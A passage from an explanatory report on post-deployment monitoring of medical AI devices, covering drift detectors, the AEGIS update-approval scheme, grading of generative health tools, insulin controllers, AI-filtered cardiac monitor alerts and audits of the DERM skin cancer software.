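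These changes were artificial, but the 30 ordinary alterations showed a similar pattern. Typically, about 87% of the change in the condensed X-rays, measured as squared distance, lay in directions that did not affect the classifier's output. The test on the condensed X-rays raised an alarm for 97% of alterations, and the test on the outputs for 52%. Both classifiers had AUROCs (0.733 and 0.714) below the study's own minimum of 0.75, but a second pair that scored above 0.75 showed the same contrast between the tests.

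The second pair showed that input monitoring can miss harm as well as exaggerate it. When the researchers shifted the outputs directly, by enough to worsen the Brier score, the output test raised an alarm every time, but the test on the condensed X-rays never did.

In Koch and colleagues' tests on retinal images, how easily a change could be detected was a poor indicator of how much harm it did. The table gives their screening model's performance in each group and the number of training images the classifier-based detector needed.

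| New batch contains only | Sensitivity | Specificity | Detection of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients (baseline) | 66% | 98% | – |
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | 66% | 97% | Always, with 500 training images |
| Patients with other conditions | 82% | 96% | Always, with 500 |
| Women | 66% | 98% | 79% of the time, with 30,000 |
| White patients | 54% | 99% | Always, with 100 |

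Of the three changes that the detector always caught, one left sensitivity the same, one raised it and one lowered it. Koch and colleagues say themselves that a shift need not mean poor performance. (The model's low sensitivity would rule it out for clinical use, but they built it only to test the detectors.)

An input alarm is therefore weak evidence of a clinical problem. Suppose that in 100 months a hospital has 5 harmful shifts, 30 harmless ones and 65 months with no shift. If the monitor detects 97% of shifts of either kind and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other months, it will give about 37 alarms, of which about 5 involve harm. The chance of a harmful shift is then 13% in a month with an alarm, compared with 5% in any month. That is too low to justify withdrawing the device, but it does justify checking the scanners, the software versions and the mix of patients, followed by a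 verified sample if the cause is still unclear.

Koch and colleagues likewise treat an alarm under the MDR as a reason to investigate, and they note that not every shift calls for a correction. The exception is an input that the device was never meant to receive, such as a retinal image too poor to interpret. A clinic would have good reason to stop using the device on such images straight away. When the new batch consisted of these images, the classifier-based detector needed only about 150 images from each batch to detect the shift.

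### Overall figures can hide a fall in a subgroup

A device that reports many findings for many kinds of patient can have a stable average error rate while some of its individual error rates get worse. When Kore and colleagues enriched a batch with patients from one hospital site, scores averaged over all 14 findings changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for single diseases, which combine sensitivity with positive predictive value, changed more. The single-disease scores were also very noisy, so a reviewer who watches all 14 will see many changes that are only noise.

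The choice of measure can also hide poor performance in a group. In Koch and colleagues' data, the screening model classified 95% of white patients' images correctly, compared with 94% for all patients, but its sensitivity for white patients was only 54%. Most of the images showed no disease that needed referral, so accuracy mainly reflected how well the model classified those images. Sensitivity was lowest, at 50%, in Native American patients, but the test set contained only 261 of their images. If disease needing referral was as common among them as in the whole set, the 50% figure is based on about 37 images showing such disease and could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

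Koch's figures describe an existing difference between groups rather than a decline over time. Subasri and colleagues come closer to showing a decline. When the hospital changed its BNP testing, their model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. Overall performance also fell, so an overall monitor might have caught the problem. It follows from simple arithmetic that a subgroup can deteriorate without overall monitoring detecting it, but there are only a few modest examples, and how often it happens is unknown.

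Input detectors are more sensitive to changes in some patient groups than in others. In Kore and colleagues' tests, replacing 5% of a batch with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients aged 65 or over. They could not explain the difference. Rarity seemed a possible reason, since only 6% of patients were in the younger group, but the detector was also more sensitive to extra inpatients, who were common, than to extra outpatients, who were less common. *TRIAGE* (2026) recommends that hospitals monitor predicted risks, confidence and inputs within subgroups while they wait for true diagnoses. Using the same alarm threshold for every group would mean much later warnings for some groups than for others.

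### AEGIS and the release of updated models

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) propose fixed rules for deciding whether a retrained model may replace the one in use, as a change control plan would require. With each new batch of patients, the software retrains the model and tests it on a fixed set of patients that it never uses for training. It then approves the new version, approves it with closer monitoring, refers it for clinical review or rejects it. Separately, it tests the version in use on the new batch and raises an alarm if that version appears unsafe.

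The drift score is the share of 34 measurements whose distribution has changed significantly. The software checks each measurement with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. Afdideh and colleagues ran 11 rounds with sepsis data from 20,336 patients and kept 4,067 of them as the fixed test set. Rounds 0 to 5 used ordinary batches from one hospital and ended in approval.

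| Round | Change in the new batch | Drift score | Sensitivity of the new version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (first version) | 0 | 72.3% | Approve |
| 6 | Half the patients come from another hospital | 0.41 | 80.9% | Approve with closer monitoring |
| 7 | None | 0 | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 8 | Extreme distortion of all 34 measurements, 100 patients | 1.00 | 69.7% | Approve; alarm for the version in use |
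| 9 | None | 0.03 | 82.4% | Approve |
| 10 | Scrambled diagnoses and measurements, 25,000 patients | 1.00 | 42.8% | Reject; alarm for the version in use |

Results from two rounds contradict Afdideh and colleagues' conclusion that the scheme consistently detected drift before performance visibly declined. In round 6, the drift score and sensitivity both rose, and in round 7, sensitivity fell although the drift score was zero. The researchers attribute the fall to the other hospital's patients, who had stayed in the training data. The fall was also small, amounting to about eight patients if sepsis was as common in the test set as in the first training set. Specificity rose at the same time, so the new version may simply have been less likely to flag patients.

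Afdideh and colleagues designed the later rounds to trigger each decision, so the experiment can show only whether the software follows its rules. It apparently broke them in round 8. A version whose sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version should go to clinical review, and the round 8 version was 2.6 points below. The rules also call for closer monitoring when the drift score is from 0.30 to 0.70 and raise an alarm when it is above 0.90, but scores between 0.70 and 0.90 trigger neither. Afdideh and colleagues describe all the thresholds as illustrative, and a manufacturer would need to fix these faults before using the scheme.

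The fixed test set is the most useful part of the design. In a second experiment, a model outlined brain tumours on scans and was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines. The model was first trained on scans taken after surgery. As the team added scans taken before surgery to the training data, the model's score on new batches rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Its score on the fixed set of post-surgery scans fell from 0.74 to 0.71, so the software rejected the new versions. A team that checked only the latest patients' scans would have released a model that had become worse at its original task.

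### Shifts that nobody tested

A detector's test results apply to the changes its developers tried, which may not resemble the changes that occur in real use. Subasri and colleagues chose their detector because it performed best on artificial noise and swapped measurements. Koch and colleagues varied image quality and patients' sex, ethnicity and other illnesses, and they acknowledge that many other changes in equipment or staff training could affect images.

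Badea and colleagues tested a change detector that kept only 64 of the 1,024 numbers a classifier computes for each X-ray. When they changed only numbers outside those 64, the detector raised no alarm in any of six trials, although it had caught every comparable change within them. Keeping more numbers would close this gap, but in their experiments it also raised the alarm rate without making the alarms better at predicting harm.

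Koch and colleagues recommend that manufacturers test detectors on past shifts from devices in actual use. This would be more realistic, but a detector tuned to past shifts may still miss a new one. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews. They found that the reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but that few mature systems in routine care had produced evidence and that hospitals had no standard thresholds for action. Random verified samples therefore remain necessary even when no automatic monitor raises an alarm.

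### Devices that write free text

A generative device that answers patients' questions or summarises their notes has no single correct output, so reviewers grade a sample of transcripts instead of calculating sensitivity in the usual way. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, propose grading for accuracy, safety and usefulness, because a correct answer can be dangerous and a safe one may not help the patient. Almost all of them work for Google, which develops such models. They treat clinicians' grades as the standard and use a second language model, preferably from a different family, when there are too many transcripts for clinicians to read.

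The model grader then needs checking against clinicians, and plain agreement is a poor measure when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose clinicians judge 20 of 1,000 answers unsafe. A grader that flags 10 of those 20, and 10 safe answers by mistake, agrees with the clinicians on 98% of answers. A grader that passes everything also agrees on 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

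κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0.49 for the first grader and 0 for the second. But the first grader misses half the unsafe answers, which matters most for safety. Clinicians also disagree with one another, so reviewers need to know how often two clinicians give the same grade before they attribute a difference to model error.

An imperfect grader can still track a trend if the grader itself doesn't change. If unsafe answers doubled from 20 to 40, the first grader's flags would rise from 20 to about 30. But the flags would also rise to 30 if the device stayed the same and an update made the grader wrongly flag 20 safe answers instead of 10. Reviewers can distinguish the two cases by having the grader re-mark a stored set of old transcripts.

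A device that relies on a language model run by another company may change without its manufacturer's knowledge when that company updates the model. Monitoring the device's inputs would not detect this, because patients' questions stay the same. One safeguard is to ask the device a fixed set of questions on a schedule and grade the answers, much as AEGIS uses its fixed test set. The reviewer should ask each question several times, because these models can answer the same question differently even when they have not changed.

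A fixed set of questions goes out of date, however. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect users to change what they ask as they gain experience with a model, so reviewers also need recent transcripts. Comparing the two helps to locate a fault. If the grader has not changed and the answers to the fixed questions get worse, the underlying model or the software around it has probably changed. If only the recent transcripts get worse, the more likely cause is a change in the users or their questions.

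## Reviewing a device's performance patient by patient

Fixed test sets and verified samples measure a device's performance across many people. The earlier contrast between dosing software for Parkinson's disease and tuberculosis screening at airports suggests that per-patient review works when one patient yields many measurable results, but not when a patient yields at most one. Automated insulin delivery should be best suited to this kind of review.

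### How an insulin controller works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated delivery system links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump through a control algorithm. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithm takes each sensor reading, predicts glucose over roughly the next 30 to 60 minutes, and changes the pump's background flow or adds a very small dose, commonly every five minutes. At that rate, it makes 288 decisions a day without a clinician approving any of them. Users of most systems still enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

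Most marketed systems use classical control methods, which engineers design rather than train on data. The MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If e is the gap between measured glucose and the target, a basic PID controller sets

insulin rate = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of past e) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

where the three K values fix how strongly it responds to each term. CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ use model predictive control. As *From algorithm to alarm* explains, this method uses a model of how insulin and food affect glucose, and picks the insulin rate that keeps predicted glucose closest to the desired level. MD-Logic uses fuzzy logic, which turns rules such as "if glucose is high and rising, give more" into graded doses.

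Learning plays a smaller part in these controllers, though the iLet starts from the user's body weight and adapts from there, and Galeano and colleagues list self-learning algorithms among the features of marketed systems. Many of these controllers would not count as AI under a narrow definition, but COCIR's definition includes classical methods. Review is much the same for controllers that adapt and those that don't, except that adaptive ones can change their behaviour without a new software version.

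### Reading a fortnight of glucose data

A continuous glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 4,032 readings in two weeks. The clinician and patient usually start from a standard report, the ambulatory glucose profile, which overlays the days on one 24-hour chart. They compare the percentage of readings in each glucose range with consensus targets. *Consensus statement on standardizing CGM evaluation metrics in Latin America* gives two: at least 70% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL (time in range), and no more than 4% below 70 mg/dL. The targets vary by patient, and *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)* recommends a time in range of only 50% for older or high-risk people.

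Suppose a patient's time in range falls from 74% to 66%.

| Glucose | First fortnight | Second fortnight | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 180 mg/dL | 967 readings (24%) | 1,290 (32%) | Below 25% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 2,984 (74%) | 2,661 (66%) | Above 70% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 81 (2%) | 81 (2%) | Below 4% |

The patient has spent nearly two more hours a day above range, with no increase in time below it, so the problem is too little insulin for the patient's needs.

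The change could still be due to chance. A reading of 200 is usually followed five minutes later by another close to 200, so it is safer to treat each day as one result than to treat the 4,032 readings as independent. If this patient's daily time in range has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the difference between two fortnights typically varies by 4.5 points, and a fall of 8 is suggestive at best. Assuming independent readings would put that variation at about 1 point and make the same fall look conclusive. With four weeks on each side, the day-by-day variation drops to 3.2 points, and a fall of 8 would be hard to put down to chance. Counted by day, the patient has supplied dozens of results rather than thousands, but that is still far more than a screening test gives.

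US rules require software that recommends changes to insulin therapy to state the period and number of data points it needs for an accurate recommendation (reproduced in LegalFix's *Insulin therapy adjustment device*). Software that only organises past glucose readings is exempt from premarket notification, according to eCFR's *Continuous glucose monitor data management system*.

### What else could explain the fall

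Even when a fall is real, the controller may not have caused it. At least four other causes could produce the same totals, so the reviewer has to check when each one occurred.

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Less insulin than before at similar glucose levels, from the date of an update or new setting | Compare similar hours before and after that date |
| Sensor | A sudden change when the patient fits a new sensor, or gaps in the data | Compare with finger-prick readings |
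| Infusion set (the tube and needle that deliver insulin) | Glucose stays high for hours although the pump reports giving more insulin | Replace the set and see whether glucose falls |
| Behaviour | Peaks after meals, with late or missing meal entries | Ask the patient about those meals |
| Illness | A greater need for insulin day and night, then recovery | Ask about symptoms and review again afterwards |

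The patient's behaviour may well explain the extra high readings. *The CRUMB study* lists wrong carbohydrate estimates and missed mealtime doses among the most common problems in practice. Delivery faults also occur. *Prediction and accuracy improvement of insulin pump in-fusion deviation* notes that air bubbles often form at low flow rates and can lead to poor treatment. If most of the extra high readings followed dinners that the patient had forgotten to enter, the controller would be an unlikely cause. If they began on the day of a software update, the controller would be a more likely cause, but one patient may have changed jobs or caught a cold in the same week, so the clinic could then look at other patients who received the update.

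The controller can hide a problem. When an infusion set delivers insulin poorly, the algorithm increases the dose and may keep glucose in range for a while, so reviewers should check insulin doses as well as glucose levels.

A faulty sensor is harder to detect because it supplies both the controller's input and the reviewer's measure of success. If it starts to read 15 mg/dL too high, the controller will steer the displayed glucose towards the target and leave the true glucose 15 mg/dL below the displayed value. A reading of 80 would count as in range when the patient's true glucose was 65. The report could look excellent while the patient had dangerous lows. Finger-prick tests can reveal the error. HbA1c, a long-term measure of blood glucose, is also independent of the sensor but is a poor indicator of lows.

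Reviewers also need to know whether the algorithm was running. The Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data and then gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin, according to Innolitics, a company that publishes copies of FDA clearance documents. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis in which one episode of severe hypoglycemia occurred during the closed-loop period, but while the algorithm was not operating. Without a record of the device's state, a reviewer might well have blamed the algorithm.

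### Whether review improves results

Changing the settings can help. In *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, young users switched to a glucose target of 100 mg/dL and an active insulin time of two hours, which makes the controller correct high glucose more readily. Average time in range rose from 71.9% to about 75%, and the share of patients who met all three targets in the example rose from 29.5% to 40%. No patient had a severe low. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention. After the change, 60% of these patients still missed at least one target, so a missed target is poor evidence of a fault.

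Galeano and colleagues report a similar difference among 8,542 older US users of the same system. Average time in range was 78.4% overall and 81.9% with the recommended settings. The study compared patients at one point in time, and those whose glucose was already stable may have been more willing to accept a stricter target.

Randomised evidence is more relevant but still indirect. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* cites a six-month trial that gave each user of automated insulin delivery a digital twin, a computer model of that person's glucose. The twin helped optimise the settings every two weeks, and both time in range and HbA1c improved. Because the trial tested frequent review together with a simulator, it does not show that reviewing the standard report every two weeks would work as well.

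Clinicians may not have to do all of the reviewing. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarises a 2020 trial by Nimri and colleagues, in which software adjusted the insulin doses of one group and physicians adjusted those of the other. Glucose was in the target range 50.2% of the time in the software group and 51.6% in the physician group. Because both groups had regular adjustments, the trial could not measure the benefit of review itself.

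### Heart monitors that filter their own alerts

An insertable cardiac monitor is a recorder about a third the size of an AAA battery that sits under the skin of the chest for up to several years. When it detects a possible abnormal rhythm, it stores a short electrocardiogram (ECG) and sends it to the clinic. Many of these alerts are false, so manufacturers have added AI that sorts them first. These filters rely on machine learning, unlike most insulin controllers. Medtronic's AccuRhythm uses neural networks trained on more than a million expert-labelled ECGs.

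The filters differ in what they do with an alert they judge to be false.

| Filter | Alert judged false | True atrial fibrillation alerts kept | True pause alerts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccuRhythm (Medtronic) | Hidden from clinicians | 99.2% | 100% |
| CARE (Abbott) | Removed from the display | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| SmartECG (Biotronik) | Labelled but still visible | 95.6% | 100% |

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to stroke, and a pause is a gap between heartbeats. The figures come from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025), Innolitics (2025) and *Implantable cardiac monitors* (Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They can't be used to rank the products, because each manufacturer's filter processed different recordings.

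Stored ECGs are well suited to retrospective checking. A cardiologist can open a recording months later, examine the same data the filter used and decide whether its output was right, without waiting for a biopsy or later illness.

Reviewers have difficulty knowing which recordings to open. Suppose a clinic's monitors produce 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are true. A filter that keeps 98% of true alerts and removes 85% of false ones would show staff 294 true alerts and 105 false ones, and hide 6 true alerts and 595 false ones. Staff would find the 105 false alerts in their ordinary work, but to find the 6 hidden true alerts, someone would have to read all 601 hidden recordings. A random check of 50 of those recordings would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the 6. Medtronic's *LINQ II™ ICM ISW* warns that AccuRhythm may classify a true episode as false and suppress it.

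Workload studies cannot measure this loss. Katapadi and colleagues compared monitors with and without Medtronic's AccuRhythm filter in 19,320 US patients. They estimated that, in a clinic with 600 patients, the filter would reduce unhelpful alerts from 5,078 to 2,110 a year and save 559 staff hours. An independent heart-rhythm specialist checked a random sample of up to 15% of the transmissions that reached the monitoring company Octagos. This sample would probably exclude anything the filter had already removed. Medtronic paid the open-access fee and employed two of the authors.

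The same gap appears in Scotland, where the health service switched on AccuRhythm for its patients in May 2025. Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, followed 445 of these patients for a year before and a year after the change. Staff viewed 4,261 alerts in the first year and 2,509 in the second. The filter accounts for 1,007 of the 1,752 fewer alerts viewed, and the rest of the drop reflects fewer alerts reaching the filter. The researchers counted the suppressed alerts by type but did not assess what happened to the patients. The software lets some alerts through however it classifies them, including those linked to symptoms and atrial fibrillation that lasts more than an hour, which should limit the harm.

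Bisignani and colleagues looked for the missing alerts directly. They drew 2,000 recordings from before the filter was applied, 500 for each of four rhythm problems. Two physicians classified each recording, and a third voted if they disagreed. The physicians confirmed 708 true events, of which SmartECG had labelled 15 as false. Twelve of the 15 patients had another episode of the same kind that the filter accepted, either earlier or within three days. One more had an accepted pause on the same day. The filter assessed no further episode of the same type in the other two.

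A patient with frequent episodes therefore has some protection, because the filter would have to fail repeatedly, but a patient whose only pause in three years is suppressed has none. Most patients are closer to the second case. In the Scottish group, 7% of patients generated over 90% of the alerts, which leaves the others with about one each a year. Under the proposed rule, a reviewer would therefore have many alerts to examine for a few patients and almost none for the rest, even though they all have the same device.

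A missed episode can matter because clinicians act on these records. In *Continuous Monitoring with Implantable Loop Recorders After Cryoballoon Ablation*, transmitted episodes in 49 patients led clinicians to telephone 22 and ask 43 to attend the clinic. Thirty patients in the study stopped taking anticoagulants, drugs that reduce the risk of stroke. If a doctor relies on a record showing no episodes when deciding whether to stop these drugs, suppressing a true episode could leave the patient unprotected.

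Rechecking old alerts with the same AI does not solve the problem. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions* retrieved stored alerts from Medtronic's network and sorted most types with the company's validated algorithms. This is efficient for research, but an algorithm tends to repeat its own mistakes. Adding another filter makes the problem worse by discarding more true alerts. HCPLive's *FDA-Cleared, AI-Assisted ECG Analyzer Algorithm Reduces False Positives in ICMs* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 the FDA cleared software from Implicity that filters the alerts remaining after the monitor's own AI. If two filters each kept 98% of true alerts and erred independently, the clinic in the example would lose 12 of its 300 true alerts instead of 6.

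A separate continuous recording is a better check because it includes episodes that the monitor never stored. *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* compared Abbott's monitor with a Holter recorder, which patients wear outside the body. The AI kept every true detection and removed 72.6% of false ones. However, only 39 of the 135 patients had atrial fibrillation during the Holter recording, and in Abbott's larger test the AI removed 2.7% of true episodes.

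### Surgical robots

The autonomous eye surgery that COCIR imagined in 2021 has not reached patients. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) reports that the surgeon Uday Devgan sat at the controls in the first human trial of a robot for cataract surgery, made by the US company Horizon. CataractCoach's *World’s First Robotic Cataract Surgery* (2025) adds that the robot's AI analyses data during the operation and guides precise movements. ForSight Robotics, a rival, claims the first "fully robot-assisted" cataract operation, but a surgeon performed that one too. These accounts come from people with a stake in the technology, who would have good reason to announce an autonomous operation if one had taken place. More automation is the aim, and ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that better AI models are enabling it in Horizon's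 system.

Horizon's robot films the eye with a high-resolution 3D camera and scans its layers in real time, so an operation can produce an enormous record. If the capsule that holds the lens tears, a reviewer could replay the images alongside the instrument's movements and might find that the AI had misjudged where the edge of the capsule was. If the surgeon and the software share control of a robot, the log must also record which of them commanded each movement.

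But a patient has at most two cataract operations, one for each eye. Thousands of images from one operation still give only one result, just as thousands of glucose readings may cover only a few dozen independent days. The recording may explain why a particular capsule tore, but it cannot show whether the robot tears capsules more often than a surgeon does. The rule therefore holds for error rates but is too strict for individual faults, which a single well-documented case can reveal.

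### What a reviewable record needs

All three cases depend on the same basic information, and a gap in any part of it limits what a reviewer can conclude.

| Item | Examples | What a reviewer cannot judge without it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Glucose readings, the ECG, surgical video | Whether the output was reasonable | Manufacturer's server or hospital |
| Output | Dose, alert verdict, instrument movement | What the device did | Manufacturer; the clinic may not see suppressed outputs |
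| Software version and settings | Update number, glucose target, whether the algorithm was running | Whether the device changed before the results did | Manufacturer, and partly the clinic |
| User action | Meal entry, override, surgeon's command | Whether a person or the device caused the result | Device log, supplemented by the user's account |
| Later outcome | Severe low, stroke, loss of vision | Whether the output did harm | Patient and treating hospitals |
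| Time | A timestamp for every item, on matching clocks | Which event came first | Each holder, often on its own clock |

Rules other than the EU logging duties also cover parts of this list. According to Innolitics, US special controls for automated insulin controllers require a stored, accessible record of critical events, and require controllers to share information such as pump status and error conditions with connected devices. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that patients can report adverse events themselves, which helps capture outcomes that no device records.

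Access to patients' data depends on their consent and a working connection. For *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults*, a clinic in Ljubljana retrieved 30 days of data for patients who had shared their records through Medtronic's online platform. It had to exclude 17 of 114 patients because they had worn the sensor too little or their reports lacked essential data. In the Scottish heart-monitor study, 104 of the 445 patients lost their connection at times. Patients whose data are missing may well be the ones who have the most trouble with the device.

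Even complete records may be split between organizations. A heart-monitor manufacturer can hold a suppressed ECG without knowing that the patient later had a stroke, while the hospital that treats the stroke may not know that the ECG exists. To find the error, someone has to obtain both records and match them by patient and time.

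## Auditing deployed devices across groups of patients

Hospitals can match records far more easily if they arrange in advance to send later diagnoses to the people who review a device. Skin Analytics, a London company, made such arrangements with NHS hospitals for DERM, its software for assessing suspected skin cancer. Its published results now cover more than 150,000 patients. Over the same period, the company replaced the algorithm, and some hospitals began to let DERM discharge patients without a dermatologist's check.

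### DERM with a second reader

A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the suspicious patch of skin through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that fits on a smartphone. DERM reports the most serious diagnosis for which the image crosses a set threshold, even if a harmless one is more likely. If it labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway. A hospital dermatologist reviews everyone else.

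*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers 14,500 cases referred to hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. DERM assessed 10,925 of them. A consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics then reviewed every case that DERM had cleared and could send it on to the hospital. The reference standard was biopsy for cancers and a dermatologist's opinion for most benign lesions. The study was part of the manufacturer's own surveillance, and its authors included company staff.

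Skin Analytics replaced version A of the algorithm with version B in April 2022.

| | Version A, Birmingham | Version A, West Suffolk | Version B, Birmingham | Version B, West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas that DERM labelled as melanoma | 133 of 140 | 32 of 33 | 58 of 58 | 18 of 18 |
| Specificity for benign lesions | 49% | 41% | 73% | 70% |
| Cases DERM cleared | 1,393 | 168 | 1,486 | 297 |
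| Cleared cases the second reader sent on | 502 | 81 | 588 | 146 |
| Cancers found among those sent on | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Thomas and colleagues concluded that these results justified removing the second reader for low-risk lesions. That conclusion depends partly on the 2,027 cases that both DERM and the second reader cleared. Few of those patients would have had a biopsy, so a cancer that both missed would have counted as a correct discharge unless the patient came back. No patient had returned to either service with cancer, but the researchers counted only returns within six months as misses, and a patient could have gone to another hospital.

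Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title, objected that DERM never assessed a quarter of the cases and that the paper did not explain why. They also noted that the share of cases with a recorded skin cancer fell with version B, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. They suspected that biopsies or their results were still pending for many cancers.

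In *Response*, the original team (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) answered both points. They listed why DERM had not assessed 3,575 lesions. The most common reasons were that the lesion was too large for the lens (786), was open or ulcerated (693), or was obscured by hair, tattoos or scars (588). Dermatologists assessed these lesions instead, which protects patients, but DERM's figures therefore do not describe everyone referred. The team agreed that missing results could have biased the accuracy figures for version B and that more missed cancers might emerge.

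Missing results probably do not explain the whole improvement. At version A's rate, hospitals would have found about 15 cancers among the 734 cases that second readers sent on under version B. Even if half of those diagnoses had still been pending, hospitals should have found seven or eight, and the chance of finding none would have been below 1 in 1,000. This estimate would be wrong if results took much longer for these cases than for others, perhaps because hospitals treated them as less urgent.

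The audit could not measure sensitivity in people with black or brown skin. Of the 94 lesions with a final diagnosis from patients in the two darkest of the six standard skin-type categories, only one was an invasive cancer. DERM referred it correctly, but one case is too few to estimate how often DERM would miss such cancers.

An outside evaluation had similar findings about the second reader. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises work that the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned at four sites. Of the cases that DERM would have discharged, second readers sent 754 (36%) to hospital, and hospitals found seven cancers among them. Most were low-risk basal cell carcinomas, a slow-growing type that rarely spreads. Without the second reader, about 1 in 300 discharged patients would have had a cancer that a dermatologist could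 have caught. Hospital dermatologists discharged 41% of the 754, so many of the extra referrals brought no benefit.

### The newest DERM figures

McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, report on 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025 in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, of which 90,236 had a final diagnosis, and a dermatologist gave every lesion a second read. The targets below come from Skin Analytics' *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK*.

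| Cancer | Confirmed cases | Sensitivity | Company's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, including the earliest stage | 1,889 | 96.9% | 95% |
| Invasive melanoma only | 1,041 | 98.1% | 95% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 95% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 90% |

These numbers are large enough to rule out chance as the reason DERM met its targets. They also imply that it missed about 59 melanomas. The negative predictive value for all skin cancers was 99.5%, so 1 in 200 cleared lesions was a cancer. About 11% of the lesions with a final diagnosis were cancers, so a device that cleared every lesion would have had a negative predictive value of 89%.

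McLauchlan and colleagues state that the second reading avoided verification bias, but it only reduced it, because a second look at a photograph is a weaker check than a biopsy. Another of their results suggests why. DERM cleared 87.1% of the benign lesions that dermatologists recognised as benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that turned out to be benign after a biopsy. DERM evidently tends to flag the lesions that worry dermatologists. If dermatologists also tend to overlook the cancers that DERM clears, the audit will often record those cancers as correct discharges.

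### DERM without a second reader

In May 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and devices, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) calls for data on DERM with and without a professional's review, and for better evidence on darker skin. Until then, people with black or brown skin should always have a second read. The British Association of Dermatologists wanted more caution and recommended that every patient get some input from a dermatologist, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*.

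NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to start with a second reader and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence" in how they run the service. Local data can only partly support that confidence. West Suffolk recorded 18 melanomas under version B and DERM found all of them, but the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 82%. A hospital of that size can check that its staff take good photographs and that results come back, but judging sensitivity requires pooled data from many hospitals.

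Results from fully autonomous use appeared in October 2026. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes a conference presentation on 8,391 patients at two hospitals, where a class III AI device discharged cases it classed as benign without a clinician looking at them. HealthDay does not name the device, but it appears to be DERM, because Lucy Thomas, who led the earlier study, presented the results, and Skin Analytics describes DERM as the only class III device for detecting skin cancer. After exclusions, the device discharged 31% of patients at one hospital and 25% at the other. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand, partly funded the study.

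The researchers described false negatives as rare and found no adverse outcomes in the available follow-up. Between 2,100 and 2,600 people left the pathway on the software's decision alone. If 1 in 200 of them had cancer, as in the company's surveillance data, that would be 10 to 13 people. Without a second reader, most of those cancers would be found only when the patient returned, and a basal cell carcinoma can grow for years before anyone seeks help. The finding is therefore good evidence against a high rate of obvious early harm, but weak evidence about the total number of missed cancers.

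Use of DERM is growing faster than this follow-up. Skin Analytics (2026) announced on 7 October that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would start using it from the autumn, in what the company calls the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. In June, Skin Analytics (2026) had announced DERM Zero, a version that works from an ordinary smartphone photograph without a dermoscope. The surveillance record comes from dermoscopic images, so it cannot show how well DERM Zero performs. Removing the dermoscope deliberately changes the inputs, so the new version needs its own audit.

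### Google's retinal software in India

Second readers checked every lesion in DERM's surveillance data. Google and its partners checked only a small random sample for their retinal software, ARDA, which had screened about 600,000 people with diabetes in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) re-examined 4,537 photographs, one per patient, taken at 45 clinics between January 2019 and July 2023. The team came mainly from Google, its sister company Verily and Aravind, the Indian hospital group that used the software.

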